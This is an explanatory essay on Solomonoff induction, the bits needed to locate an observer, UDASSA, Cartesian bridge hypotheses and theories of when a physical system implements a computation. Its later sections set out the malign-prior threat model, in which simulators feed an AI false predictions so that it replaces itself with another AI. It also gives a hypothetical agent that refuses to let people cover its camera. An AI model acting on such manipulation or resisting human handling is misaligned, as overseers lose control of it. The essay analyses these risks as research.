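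The last row needs more explanation. If we write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on in order, the result contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe and everything the robot has recorded. But to find the string 10110010, we have to ask for the 178th number, and 178 in binary is 10110010, so the address is the string itself. An endless series of coin tosses is no better, because a given string of n bits typically turns up after about 2^n tosses, and its position therefore takes about n bits to write down. Hutter calls a theory like this a theory of nothing.

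The last row assumes that the robot writes out its address in full, which Hutter's formal rule doesn't require. Under the rule, s can be any program, so it could ignore the list of numbers, compute our universe itself and read the robot's percepts from that. The total would then be about 17,100 bits, close to the other rows. Because the rule counts only the sum, it can't determine the boundary between the world and the observer, just as it couldn't distinguish between the three-state cycle and the clock. Hutter suggests that a non-trivial q in the best pair might be evidence that an objective world exists. This evidence looks weak, since a small change of programming language could move all of q into s. The rule does prevent a theory from looking simple by omitting information it needs to predict anything.

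Hutter's rule also covers theories that give only probabilities. Such a theory needs additional bits to record what happened: one for each event with a probability of one half, two for each with a probability of one quarter, and log₂(1/p) in general. Similarly, if a theory makes you equally likely to be in any of N places, recording your address takes log₂ N bits. This is few compared with ordinary noise. If each pixel of a million-pixel camera adds one random bit per frame, then at 30 frames a second the noise takes 30 million bits every second, while the robot's address is recorded only once.

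Hutter also argues that a shorter theory is more likely to predict correctly. Suppose your universe comes from a 20-bit program, and every 20-bit program is equally likely. A shorter program still works if we add bits at the end that it never reads, so a 10-bit program has 2^10, or 1,024, versions of 20 bits, while a 14-bit program has only 64. You are therefore 16 times as likely to be in the shorter program's universe, the same ratio as in Solomonoff induction. This proof assumes an observer who sees the entire universe, so s isn't needed. The argument supports counting the bits of the physics, but to count the bits of the address in the same way, Hutter has to assume that observers' programs are also drawn at random, and he doesn't argue for this separately.

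### Working out an address

An address that picks out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe might take roughly 326 bits. The observable universe has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years and a volume of about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes log₂(3.6 × 10^80), or about 267.6 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so picking out one second takes about 58.6 more. This illustrative estimate ignores the expansion of space and assumes that the program already has a coordinate system.

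Greater precision requires few extra bits. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres, is far smaller than anything physicists can measure. Specifying a position within the cubic metre to that precision takes about 116 bits in each direction, or about 347 in all. A second contains about 1.9 × 10^43 Planck times, so picking one takes another 144 bits. Including the bits needed to locate the cubic metre and the second, the total is about 817 bits, or roughly 100 bytes.

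Hutter gets a much shorter address by listing objects instead of places. If there have been about 3 × 10^22 stars, we can sort them by the date they formed and give the Sun's number in 75 bits. Picking out the Earth takes three more bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. This is 215 bits fewer than it takes to specify a cubic metre and a second, mainly because most of space is empty.

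But Hutter's sum leaves out the instructions for recognising a star, a planet and a person. If these take more than 215 bits, or about 27 bytes, his address is longer than the coordinates. A program might recognise stars by their mass and temperature, but 27 bytes seems far too few for recognising people as well. A program that uses coordinates also needs extra instructions, for following the robot as it moves. The Earth travels around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so a cubic metre that is fixed relative to the Sun will contain the robot for only a tiny fraction of a second.

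Once the program has found the right cubic metre, it has to read the percepts. Suppose they are stored in a memory chip. Locating one corner of the chip to within 100 nanometres takes about 23 bits for each of three coordinates, or 70 in all. Specifying the chip's orientation takes three angles at 16 bits each, which adds 48. The program must also specify how far apart the memory cells are, what order to read them in, which voltage counts as a 1 and how often to look. If these instructions and the ones for following the robot take 550 bits, locating the observer takes 994 bits in total, close to the 1,000 in the table. For a person, the program would have to find the right nerves and decode their signals, and nobody knows how long those instructions would be.

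Many of these bits make no difference to what the robot believes. If two physical hypotheses put the robot in the same place with the same wiring, both include the same 1,000 bits, which cancel when the robot compares the hypotheses. The total is also small compared with the data. An uncompressed black-and-white image with a million pixels has eight million bits, so a theory that shortens the record by even one percent saves 80,000 bits per image, far more than the 17,000 needed to specify the theory.

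The length of the observer's address affects comparisons between worlds of different sizes. Suppose a second world has the same laws but 1,024 times the volume, and contains only one observer with the robot's percepts. The observer's address takes ten more bits there, so the robot should favour the smaller world by 1,024 to 1. If the larger world instead contains 1,024 such observers, each has 1/1,024 of the weight of the single observer in the smaller world, so the two worlds are equally probable. With addresses of this kind, the comparison depends on the number of such observers per cubic metre rather than their total number.

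### Why special places have shorter addresses

These calculations give every place an address of the same length, but a program can describe some places more briefly. The first star to form needs only a few bits on Hutter's list, while the Sun needs 75. Star number 2^70 also has a short address, because "2 to the power of 70" is much shorter to write than most numbers of that size. A physical landmark, such as "next to the heaviest black hole", might also be shorter than a set of coordinates. An event 1,000 seconds after the Big Bang takes about 10 bits to date instead of 59.

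Few places can have an address much shorter than the standard one, because there are few short strings. If the standard address has b bits, at most 2^(b−10) places, or one in 1,024, can have an address at least ten bits shorter. For addresses at least 50 bits shorter, the limit is about one in 10^15.

The length of the observer's address hardly matters if the observer has only one possible location. But suppose two robots have received exactly the same percepts, one in an ordinary room and the other beside a landmark that makes its address 50 bits shorter. Each should then believe, at odds of 2^50 to 1, that it is the robot beside the landmark, and the robot in the ordinary room will be wrong. Someone might even put a copy of a robot in an easily described place to influence what the original believes.

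### The universal distribution and observer-moments

Some people treat weights like these as a general answer to the question of who and where you are likely to be. Their view is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the *UDASSA* entry on Issa Rice's wiki, the computer scientist Wei Dai first proposed it on a mailing list about theories in which everything possible exists. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, apparently reinvented it in 2011.

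The universal distribution is essentially Solomonoff's prior. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Hal Finney calls the probability that this distribution assigns to a string of bits the string's measure. The second half of the name, ASSA, is an assumption about observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too brief for the observer to notice any change. Under this assumption, observers should reason as though their present observer-moment were drawn at random from all observer-moments, each with probability proportional to its measure. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) describes the distribution as his account of what exists and the assumption as, roughly, his account of how we know about it.

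These definitions don't refer to a physical world. Christiano has said that he applies the measure directly to subjective states, not to places in a world, so his view is close to Müller's observer-first theory. To derive an observer's address from this view, we also have to assume something about the programs that print the observer's experience.

LessWrong's *UDASSA* lists a November 2021 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that explains what this assumption involves. In his picture, the computer first simulates a world on its work tape, then a "claw" extracts one observer's observations from that world and prints them. Carlsmith splits this picture into two claims. The first is that the shortest program for your observations builds a world and extracts you from it. The second is that the program has two separate parts, one string of bits for the world and another for the claw, like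 Hutter's q and s.

If both claims are true, we can compare observers in the same world by the lengths of their claws and ignore the length of the world's program. If one claw takes 1,000 bits and another takes 1,003, you are eight times as likely to be the first observer as the second.

Carlsmith finds the first claim more plausible than the second, because the shortest program might use the same bits for both jobs. For instance, a claw could treat the world's own program as a set of coordinates and go to the place they give. That place would have an extremely short address, even though its surroundings were ordinary. This example still has a recognisable claw, but a cleverer program might have no part identifiable as the address.

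### Which claw?

Even if every program has a separate claw, the claw's form affects the answers. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. After heads they put one person in room 0, and after tails they put identical people in rooms 0 and 1. You wake up in one of the rooms and can't see its number. If the claw is "take the observations from the room with this number", followed by one bit for the number, the three possible people have equal weight, and the probability of heads is one third.

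Suppose the program can leave out the room number when there is only one room. The program for heads becomes one bit shorter, which doubles its weight and raises the probability of heads to one half. A claw that picks one of the people at random also gives one half, because the two people after tails then share the weight of a single world. The choice between one third and one half, which philosophers have debated for decades in similar cases, depends here on a single bit in a hypothetical program.

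In another of Carlsmith's examples, ten people are in ten rooms numbered with the first ten primes. They have hats of different sizes, and pigeons sing songs of varying popularity on some of the hats. On simpler theories, these details don't matter, and each person has a one in ten chance of being you. UDASSA gives the highest chance to whoever has the shortest description, which might depend on the primes, the hats or the pigeons. Carlsmith thinks that someone in this position can only guess what the theory implies. You might guess that the chances are equal, since you have no reason to think that one person's description is shorter than another's. But the equal chances would then come from not knowing whose description is shortest, and the theory would have contributed little.

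A related worry is that the program has to find an observer at all. Instructions for reading the state of one particular quark should be much shorter than instructions for finding a brain and decoding its nerves. So if you were an average product of short programs, you would expect to be something much simpler. A defender can reply that you already know your percepts, which rules out any program that prints a quark's history. Bayes' rule permits this reply, but it means that, under the theory, an observer like you was improbable until you updated on your percepts. Carlsmith admits that rival theories don't explain why you are an observer either.

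### Easily found observers

The most uncomfortable consequence is that your probability of being one of several identical people depends on that person's address. Put identical people in rooms numbered from one to a million, and suppose that each claw ends with the room number in binary. Room 1 needs one bit and room 10 needs four, so you are eight times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10, and about half a million times as likely to be there as in room 1,000,000. But all of these people are equally real, and it is hard to see why a room number should affect which of them you expect to be.

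Suppose there are only two rooms, numbered 1 and 10 in binary, so the theory gives room 1 a probability of two thirds. Someone offers each occupant a bet that pays $40 in room 1 and loses $60 in room 2. Each expects to gain about $6.67 on average, so both accept. Together they lose $20 every time someone makes the offer.

Supporters can point out that equal chances don't work if there are infinitely many rooms, because no equal probability for each room can add up to one. Weights that shrink as addresses get longer can add up to one, so the theory still gives definite answers. The theory may also explain why you shouldn't expect to be a Boltzmann brain, even though these chance-formed brains might vastly outnumber ordinary people over endless time. The weights of all possible places add up to no more than one, and only a minute fraction of those places contain such a brain. Unless those places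 have unusually short addresses, all the Boltzmann brains together get very little weight, while people who live within the first 14 billion years have fairly short addresses.

Christiano's main example is a computer that runs a simulated person on wires two atoms thick, and is then split lengthwise into two computers with wires one atom thick. If a claw points to one layer of atoms, two equally long programs extract the person from the thick computer, one for each layer. After the split there are still two such programs, so the total weight stays the same, and Christiano doesn't have to say when one person became two. But he has to accept that a person on thick wires has twice the weight of a person on thin ones, although neither could feel any difference. Thickness wouldn't matter if the claw selected whole computers, or the computations they run, instead of layers of atoms.

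### Language dependence and Dai's change of mind

The length of an address, like that of any description, depends on the programming language. Schmidhuber (1997) dismisses the choice of machine as unimportant because of the invariance theorem. But the theorem permits differences large enough to overturn any conclusion about where you are. Suppose a language has a six-bit command that means "the cubic metre around this desk, now". That location's address then takes six bits instead of 326, and its weight relative to places in other galaxies rises by a factor of 2^320. The theorem allows this because the translator into an ordinary language can contain the 326-bit address.

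Dai himself later argued against the view in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007), pointing out that there are infinitely many universal machines, each with its own universal distribution. If one of these distributions is the objective measure, some machine must be uniquely suited to define it, and Dai could not imagine what would justify choosing one. A designer who only needs a reasonable prior for a robot can choose a common language and accept that the choice is partly arbitrary. UDASSA is harder to defend this way if it is meant to measure how much of reality each observer makes up, because that shouldn't depend on anyone's choice of language.

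Dai's other complaint was that computation is only a small part of mathematics. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, had already taken up a related challenge from Dai about halting oracles, imaginary devices that can tell whether any program will ever stop. No computer can do this, so the universal distribution gives such devices a probability of zero. Finney concluded that we shouldn't base a theory of everything on this distribution unless we are absolutely certain that halting oracles can't exist. A bridge axiom raises the same difficulty.

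A third dispute was about what the weights are for. In the discussion under Dai (2007), *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Finney considered a choice in which one case has 91 different people and the other has one. He found it compelling that you should expect to be in the larger group, but thought people would ignore this probability when choosing and go by what happened to the survivors they cared about. He took this as a flaw in Dai's thought experiment. It could also be a reason to doubt that an agent needs the probability of being a particular person to act well.

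Dai writes in *UDT2 and against UD ASSA* that he came up with UDASSA and moved away from it before he developed updateless decision theory. In the two-room example, an updateless agent that cares equally about both occupants doesn't have to ask which one it is. It compares the two policies and refuses the bet, because accepting loses $20 in total.

This agent still needs to weight each occupant's gains and losses. It could base these weights on the lengths of the addresses, but they would then represent how much it cares about each occupant, not how likely it is to be that occupant. It would accept the bet, because it would value a dollar in room 1 twice as much as a dollar in room 2. Carlsmith objects that this is like caring less about people because of the colour of their hats.

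## How a costly bridge distorts an agent's predictions

When a robot compares two theories of physics that put it in the same place, the thousand or so bits that locate it cancel out. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, argue that these bits still do harm. They think a Cartesian agent's bridge probably takes more bits than the laws of physics, so most of the agent's hypothesis would be about where its camera is and how to read it. That would undermine the agent's preference for simplicity, which people justify by pointing to the simple laws of nature.

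Kosoy and Appel give no figures for the length of a bridge compared with that of physics. A 1,000-bit bridge would be short next to Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for known physics, but a bridge to a human brain might be far longer, and a future theory of physics far shorter. One reader of Appel's *Summary of the acausal attack issue for AIXI* (2021) saw no reason to expect complicated bridges, since a bridge could be as short as "output the values at position 0,0". That would work only if the robot's memory happened to be somewhere that easy to specify. The comparison with physics is therefore uncertain, but some of the problems that Kosoy and Appel predict don't depend on it.

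### Slow learning

An agent needs more data to find a long bridge than a short one. The standard reply is that a Solomonoff predictor would hardly notice the difference. Let K be the description length of the process that really generates the bits. That process has a weight of about 2^−K in the predictor's mixture, so the predictor gives any data at least 2^−K times their true probability. If we charge log₂(1/p) bits for giving a probability of p to the bit that arrives, the predictor can expect to lose at most K bits, over all time, compared with someone who knew the process from the start. In terms of squared errors, this becomes

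Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ K × (ln 2)/2,

where pₜ is the predictor's probability that bit t is a 1, qₜ is the true probability, and E is the expected value. A 1,000-bit bridge raises this limit by about 347. In a world without chance, a fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, so the bridge accounts for at most about 1,000 such guesses, compared with the eight million bits in a single camera image.

Kosoy and Appel answer that agents people can build may do much worse. Suppose an agent has to guess an n-digit password and learns only whether each guess is right. The password takes about 3.3n bits to specify, but finding it takes about 10ⁿ/2 guesses on average. Going from three digits to six raises the number of bits from about 10 to 20, but the average number of guesses from about 500 to 500,000. This doesn't contradict the error bound, because the agent can predict very accurately that its guesses will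 be wrong while still going without its reward.

Kosoy and Appel also cite a guarantee by Russo and Van Roy for an agent that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. According to Kosoy and Appel, the time the agent needs to reach a given standard grows as the square of its initial uncertainty in bits, so doubling the bits quadruples the time. The guarantee is only an upper limit on that time, and the agent may learn faster.

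A bridge also seems easier to learn than a password, because a robot with a camera can improve it piece by piece. A bridge that gets half the pixels right predicts better than one that gets none right. Without such intermediate steps the search would be hopeless, since there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits. How much a long bridge slows a real agent therefore depends on how the agent searches. Kosoy and Appel hadn't yet proved that their own alternative learns faster.

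Their other answer is that the error bound limits the total error but not when the errors come. Suppose a wrong hypothesis is 30 bits shorter than the right one and agrees with it for ten years. When they finally disagree, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a billion. This adds 30 bits to its total error, and a bound of 1,000 bits allows 33 such mistakes. A small total doesn't help if one of them is irreversible.

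In the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one person relied on the error bound to defend a computable version of Solomonoff induction. Another replied that a program with goals of its own could wait any length of time before making a false prediction, and said they might pay $400 for a post that proved otherwise. The bound also covers only percepts the agent receives, so it doesn't limit errors in predicting the results of actions the agent never takes.

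A shorter bridge would help with the first problem, since a 100-bit bridge would add only 35 to the limit on squared errors. It wouldn't prevent late errors, because a rival hypothesis with a 30-bit advantage can cause one however long the bridge is.

### A towel over the camera

Suppose somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera, and all the pixels go black for the first time. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy points out that a Cartesian AI might take seriously the strange hypothesis that ordinary physics holds unless all the pixels are black, in which case the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes.

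Suppose the test "every pixel is 0" takes 10 bits to write and "double the constant" takes another 10. The exception then adds 20 bits to ordinary physics, so the agent favours ordinary physics by about a million (2^20) to 1. The agent's percepts can't have changed these odds, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions until the pixels go black. Physically, though, the exception is about certain charges in one particular machine. If the program had to describe those charges from scratch, it would need about 1,000 more bits, and the odds would be 2^1,020 to 1.

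Many other things could happen when the pixels go black. Their combined weight can't exceed the weight of the test itself, so on these figures the agent could assign a probability of up to about one in a thousand to some unprecedented change. An agent that cared about the people in the room might refuse to let anyone cover its lens, because even a tiny chance of altering all of chemistry is a large expected loss.

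If the room looks the same after a towel has covered the camera once, the agent can rule out any lasting change. But it can't use the camera to rule out the hypothesis that the constant changes only while the pixels are black, and it still hasn't tested other simple patterns, such as all white. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that priors based on different programming languages converge as data accumulate, but this doesn't help predict an event that has never happened.

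The million-to-one odds would be the same whether locating the camera took 10 bits or 10,000, because they come from stating the exception in terms of percepts. The number of bits needed to locate the camera determines only how much less likely the exception would be if the agent had to state it in terms of physics.

Designers might be able to remove the shortcut without giving up bridges. The shortcut exists because the physics and the bridge are parts of one program, so the laws can refer to the bridge's output while adding almost nothing to the program's length. If designers stored the transition law and the bridge separately, and didn't let the law refer to percepts, an exception in the law would have to include its own description of the camera. Exceptions in the bridge would still add little length, which is reasonable, since a camera may well work differently after somebody has handled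 it.

### Where the agent came from

People find a theory more credible if it explains why they exist. Evolution does this, and it also has practical uses, such as predicting that heavy use of antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. Kosoy and Appel argue that a Cartesian agent can't reason this way, because it treats its own existence as an axiom that needs no explanation.

This is true of Alice, the machine that exchanges bits with Everett, because none of her four hypotheses covers anything before the first bit. It seems too strong as a claim about Solomonoff induction. Suppose one theory gives a robot like this one a 1 in 10 chance of ever existing, another gives it one in a million, and the two otherwise predict the same percepts. A reasoner that counted its own existence as evidence would favour the first theory by 100,000 to 1.

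A Solomonoff predictor can get the same odds without explicitly counting its existence. A program that simulates a world and prints the robot's percepts has to include the outcomes of the chance events that led to the robot, because a world without the robot has no percepts to print. Specifying those outcomes takes about 3.3 bits under the first theory and 19.9 under the second. The difference of 16.6 bits again gives odds of 100,000 to 1.

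The predictor loses this evidence if the shortest program starts with the robot already switched on, though it could still learn about evolution from fossils and bacterial cultures. Either way, the length of the bridge matters much less than whether the agent's hypotheses include the past.

### Simulations with cheaper bridges

A long bridge also allows for hypotheses in which someone else supplies the agent's percepts. Paul Christiano first made this argument. Kosoy and Appel present it with two characters: Kappa, a superintelligent Cartesian AI in our world, and Mu, an agent in a purely hypothetical one.

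1. One of the programs in Kappa's prior generates Mu's world. For the argument to work, that world must have short laws and still produce intelligent life.
2. Mu wants to influence our world, although it can never reach it, and has enough computing power to work out what Kappa perceives.
3. Mu simulates Kappa's surroundings and writes the percepts somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain particles. A program can then read them with a short bridge.
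4. If this program is much shorter than one that describes our world and finds Kappa in it, Kappa becomes almost certain that it is in Mu's simulation. It must also understand Mu well enough to guess what Mu wants.
5. At a moment of its choosing, Mu makes the simulation depart from reality. In Kosoy's example, Kappa predicts disaster unless it replaces itself with a different AI. By the time the prediction fails, the new AI is already in charge.

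The table uses Hutter's guess for the laws of our world and invented figures for the rest.

| | Kappa in our world | Kappa in Mu's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of our world | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Laws of Mu's world | 0 | 500 |
| Finding Kappa and its percepts | 1,000 | 300 |
| Finding Mu's particles | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 17,000 | 16,900 |

Finding Kappa takes fewer bits in the second column because Mu is interested only in powerful AIs about to make important decisions, and there are far fewer of those than places in the universe. Mu's own calculations find those AIs without making the program longer. The saving of 100 bits makes Kappa favour the simulation by 2^100 to 1. A human bystander with the same evidence wouldn't have to agree, because Mu has no reason to simulate the bystander's percepts.

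These odds depend heavily on the assumed bit counts. Kappa would favour our world by 2^100 to 1 if its bridge took 800 bits instead of 1,000, or if the laws of Mu's world took 700 bits instead of 500. Wyeth similarly reduces the dispute to whether the other world's laws take more bits than a pointer to the agent in ours. Of all the consequences, this version of the simulation argument depends most on how many bits it takes to locate the agent.

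The table includes 16,000 bits for our laws in Mu's total because of a doubt a commenter raised under Appel's post. There are far fewer simple worlds than complicated ones, so most complicated worlds can't have a simple world devoted to them, and a program has to specify which one Mu is simulating. Appel replied that a world with a very influential AI would attract more attention than most. Another commenter suggested that simulators could use the data reaching them from the AI to infer which world they were connected to and respond accordingly, so one strategy would work for many worlds.

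Wyeth, who once rejected the argument and now takes it more seriously, lists further conditions for it to work. Life in Mu's world probably has to appear early, because late moments take more bits to specify. Mu may have to coordinate with other simulators. Our world has to be computable, and preferably simple. Wyeth also suspects that caring so much about influencing worlds one can never reach is a philosophical mistake.

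*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses whether anyone could understand such a prior well enough to control it while lacking the computing power to use it. One reply in the post's discussion is that gaps like this are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency.

Kappa might also become less vulnerable over time, since every important decision that passes without interference is evidence against the hypotheses that predicted interference. Wyeth expects such an agent to learn eventually that nobody is interfering, though perhaps only after many years. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, replies that simulators can abandon a simulation after interfering and restart from an untouched copy, so their total weight needn't fall.

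Dai's version of the argument doesn't require simulated agents to have a shorter bridge. Suppose the simulators' world has the same laws as ours and runs a trillion simulations, each about as easy to specify as the real Kappa. Kappa would then give odds of about a trillion to 1 that it was simulated. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the part about Solomonoff induction isn't essential. If they are right, shortening the bridge wouldn't solve the problem, and removing it might not either.

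Kosoy and Appel accept that simulators could still target a physicalist agent. They claim only that the simulation hypothesis would lose its overwhelming advantage, because the agent's hypotheses wouldn't need the added complexity of a bridge. The agent would instead search each possible world for places where its own source code runs. Kosoy says in Filan's interview that a Cartesian agent might even learn to reason this way by itself. AIXI couldn't, because it is uncomputable and so has no finite source code to search for.

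## When a physical system runs a given computation

A robot could search each possible world for places where its own program runs, treat whatever the program receives there as its percepts, and rule out every world in which the program runs nowhere. It would then not need a long address to locate its percepts, but it would need a test for implementation, the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system runs. The test can't rely on a manufacturer's account of which program is running, because a physical hypothesis contains only particles and fields. Philosophers have argued for nearly forty years about whether those physical facts determine which computations a system runs.

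### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that they don't, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It concerns finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next.

A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock's surroundings keep acting on it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Over four seconds it passes through four different states, which we can call 1, 2, 3 and 4. If "A" is defined as "state 1 or state 3" and "B" as "state 2 or state 4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, so by this definition it has run the automaton. The laws of physics also explain each step, since they take the rock from state 1 to state 2. With a different grouping, the same four seconds become a run of A, A, B, C. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing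 and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes Putnam's theorem, which extends this result to every ordinary open system and any number of steps, for automata without inputs or outputs.

John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time, and that a big enough wall would match any program. He concluded that computation isn't part of physics, and that a thing computes only relative to somebody who interprets it that way. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are computational states. If inner states are so easy to find, any system with the right inputs and outputs also has the right inner states, and functionalism becomes a theory about behaviour. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates a further consequence, that if the right computation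 is enough for consciousness, then rocks, clouds and the economy are conscious.

The robot's problem is more practical. If every rock runs its program, the robot will find a copy of itself in every world that contains a rock, and for any sequence of percepts, some grouping of the rock's physical states will make the copy have received it. The search would then not help the robot work out which of those worlds it is in.

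### What would have happened otherwise

Putnam's grouping covers only what the rock actually did. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a review of objections to machine consciousness, uses multiplication to explain why this isn't enough for the rock to run a computation. A device that gives 9 for 3 × 3 isn't necessarily multiplying, since a sign with a 9 painted on it gives the same answer. To count as multiplying, the device must also be one that would have given 20 for 4 × 5. If a dog had knocked the rock over in the second second, the rock would have gone into a state that is neither A nor B. A laptop's memory cell, by contrast, would still have held its 1 if the room had been a little warmer.

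This requirement can be met too cheaply, as David Chalmers pointed out. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays as it is, such as a scratch that could have been longer or shorter. We can then label the combinations like this:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short scratch | A | B | A | B |
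| Long scratch | B | A | B | A |

The rock has a short scratch and goes through the states A, B, A, B. With a long scratch, it would have gone through B, A, B, A. So A would have led to B, and B to A, however the rock had started out. This works because "A" now stands for a collection of unrelated combinations of physical properties.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, therefore proposed a stricter condition. In a combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of values, like the contents of a row of memory cells, and a separate part of the physical system must represent each value. The program's rule determines each cell's next value from the current values. Ten cells with two possible values each have 1,024 combinations, and the system must be disposed to make the correct transition from each one, although it is in only one at a time. Engineers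 design a laptop's circuits to do this. In the rock, we could choose ten grains and call each one hot or cold, but heat will spread between them regardless of the rule.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to the appeal to what a system would have done with other inputs. He defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of a program, the series of states it goes through on one run. His argument uses a robot whose inputs we know in advance. If we delete, one at a time, the branches of its program that these inputs never trigger, the robot behaves exactly as before, but by the end it is only replaying a trace. Bishop finds it hard to believe that its experience would fade because we removed parts it never used.

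This objection is serious for a theory of consciousness, including Chalmers's principle that systems with the same functional organisation have the same experiences. It matters less for a robot that has to predict and act. The robot needs to know what would follow from each decision it might make, and a recording of one run doesn't contain that information.

### Recoding the inner states

Requiring separate parts doesn't completely remove the problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate Chalmers's condition in terms of causal models, in which one can set a variable directly and see what changes. They use a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees, who see two pairs of pictures and judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither.

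One method checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. Another checks the first pair and then works out the final answer, whether the pairs are alike, directly from all four pictures. The second method never records whether the second pair matches. But we can recover this from its two inner values, because the second pair matches exactly when "first pair matches" and "pairs are alike" are both true or both false. If a mapping may recode the inner values before comparing them with an algorithm's, the second method also runs the first.

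Sutter and colleagues generalised this in 2025, as Geiger and colleagues report. If any recoding is allowed, every neural network that solves a task runs every algorithm for that task, provided that the network is big enough and loses almost no information between layers. Their result is stronger than Putnam's because the recoded system also responds correctly when someone intervenes on it.

Sutter and colleagues proved that the strange recodings exist but had difficulty learning them in practice. For a network trained on the picture task, a much simpler recoding, rotating the space of values in one layer, was enough to reveal the algorithm psychologists had proposed. Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition of implementation but add that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, a child who really compares pairs should still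 succeed when arrows replace the faces. This standard also makes sense for the robot, which needs a bridge that works for percepts it hasn't received yet.

### Mechanisms with a job

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini starts from mechanisms instead of mappings. On his account, a physical system computes if it has the function of processing states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A laptop's transistors have this function because people made and use them for it, whereas no part of a rock has the function of being in state A. This agrees with what most people expect, but a robot searching a physical hypothesis would have to recognise functions among particles. A function depends on how something came to exist or what it is for, so a laptop that formed by chance might run the same program without having any function.

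*Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) sets conditions that refer more directly to physics. The system needs an organised way to write data in and read results out, its computational states must survive small disturbances, and its transitions must match those of the abstract process. A thrown rock doesn't meet these conditions, even though someone could calculate its path. Colliding balls can meet them if someone arranges the balls so that their collisions carry out logical operations. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by counting how many independent outputs a system produces in response to distinct inputs. Renaming a wall's states doesn't create new outputs, so the wall scores about zero.

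Even a genuine computer can be interpreted as running more than one computation. A circuit that outputs a high voltage only if both inputs are high computes AND if high means 1. The same circuit computes OR if high means 0, because it then outputs a 1 whenever at least one input is 1. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* mentions such a system, whose interpretation depends on what uses its output. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one physical system to run several complex automata at once.

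Knowing its own code can help the robot choose between the labellings. If its program computes AND at this point, only the labelling in which high means 1 fits, so the robot also learns which voltage stands for which digit. But if the program does exactly the same thing with 0 and 1 swapped throughout, the robot can't tell from its code which labelling is right.

### Reading beliefs off a machine

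A robot might look for its beliefs in the physical world instead of its program. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, state when this is consistent. A machine has a set of states and a rule, possibly with an element of chance, for how each input changes them. An interpretation map assigns every state y a belief P_y(h), the probability of each hypothesis h about something hidden. The interpretation also includes a model, φ(s|h), which gives the probability of the input s if h is true. In the simplest case, where the hidden fact never changes, the condition is

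P_y(h) × φ(s|h) = P_y(s) × P_y′(h)

whenever the input s can take the machine from y to y′. Here P_y(s) is the probability of s averaged over the beliefs in y. This is Bayes' rule: the belief attached to the new state has to be the correct revision of the old one.

One of their machines only keeps a count, adding 1 for each head and subtracting 1 for each tail. They interpret it as working out whether a coin favours heads or tails, where the favoured side comes up 75 percent of the time. But the condition also holds for an interpretation that uses 60 percent instead. The table gives the machine's belief that the coin favours heads under each interpretation.

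| Count | Favoured side 75% | Favoured side 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

In the 75 percent column, a count of 1 corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. Another head triples the odds to 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, which is the belief listed for a count of 2. The 60 percent column works the same way, except that each head multiplies the odds by 1.5. Nothing inside the counter favours either column. Virgo and colleagues stress that a machine can have several consistent interpretations, and that choosing one may require outside information, such as what the designer intended. But the choice isn't completely free. Virgo and Biehl write in *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, a summary of their later project, that only some systems can be consistently interpreted as agents.

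Virgo and colleagues prove that if heat can shake a rock from any of its states into any other, whatever the input, then the rock's beliefs must be the same in every state, so it never learns anything. Strictly, the same proof applies to a laptop, because there is a tiny chance that stray radiation will flip any combination of its bits. The condition is exact, and they leave approximate versions to later work.

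If we instead describe the rock as Putnam did, going from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 whatever happens, it satisfies a more general version of the condition. That version allows the hidden fact to change over time and puts no limit on what a machine may believe after an input it had considered impossible. So we can interpret the rock as completely certain of one fixed series of inputs, which it keeps expecting however often it is wrong. The rock would be a very poor reasoner, but the interpretation is consistent. The robot could exclude the rock by requiring that a machine's beliefs respond to evidence, as the robot's own do.

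### How much work the mapping may do

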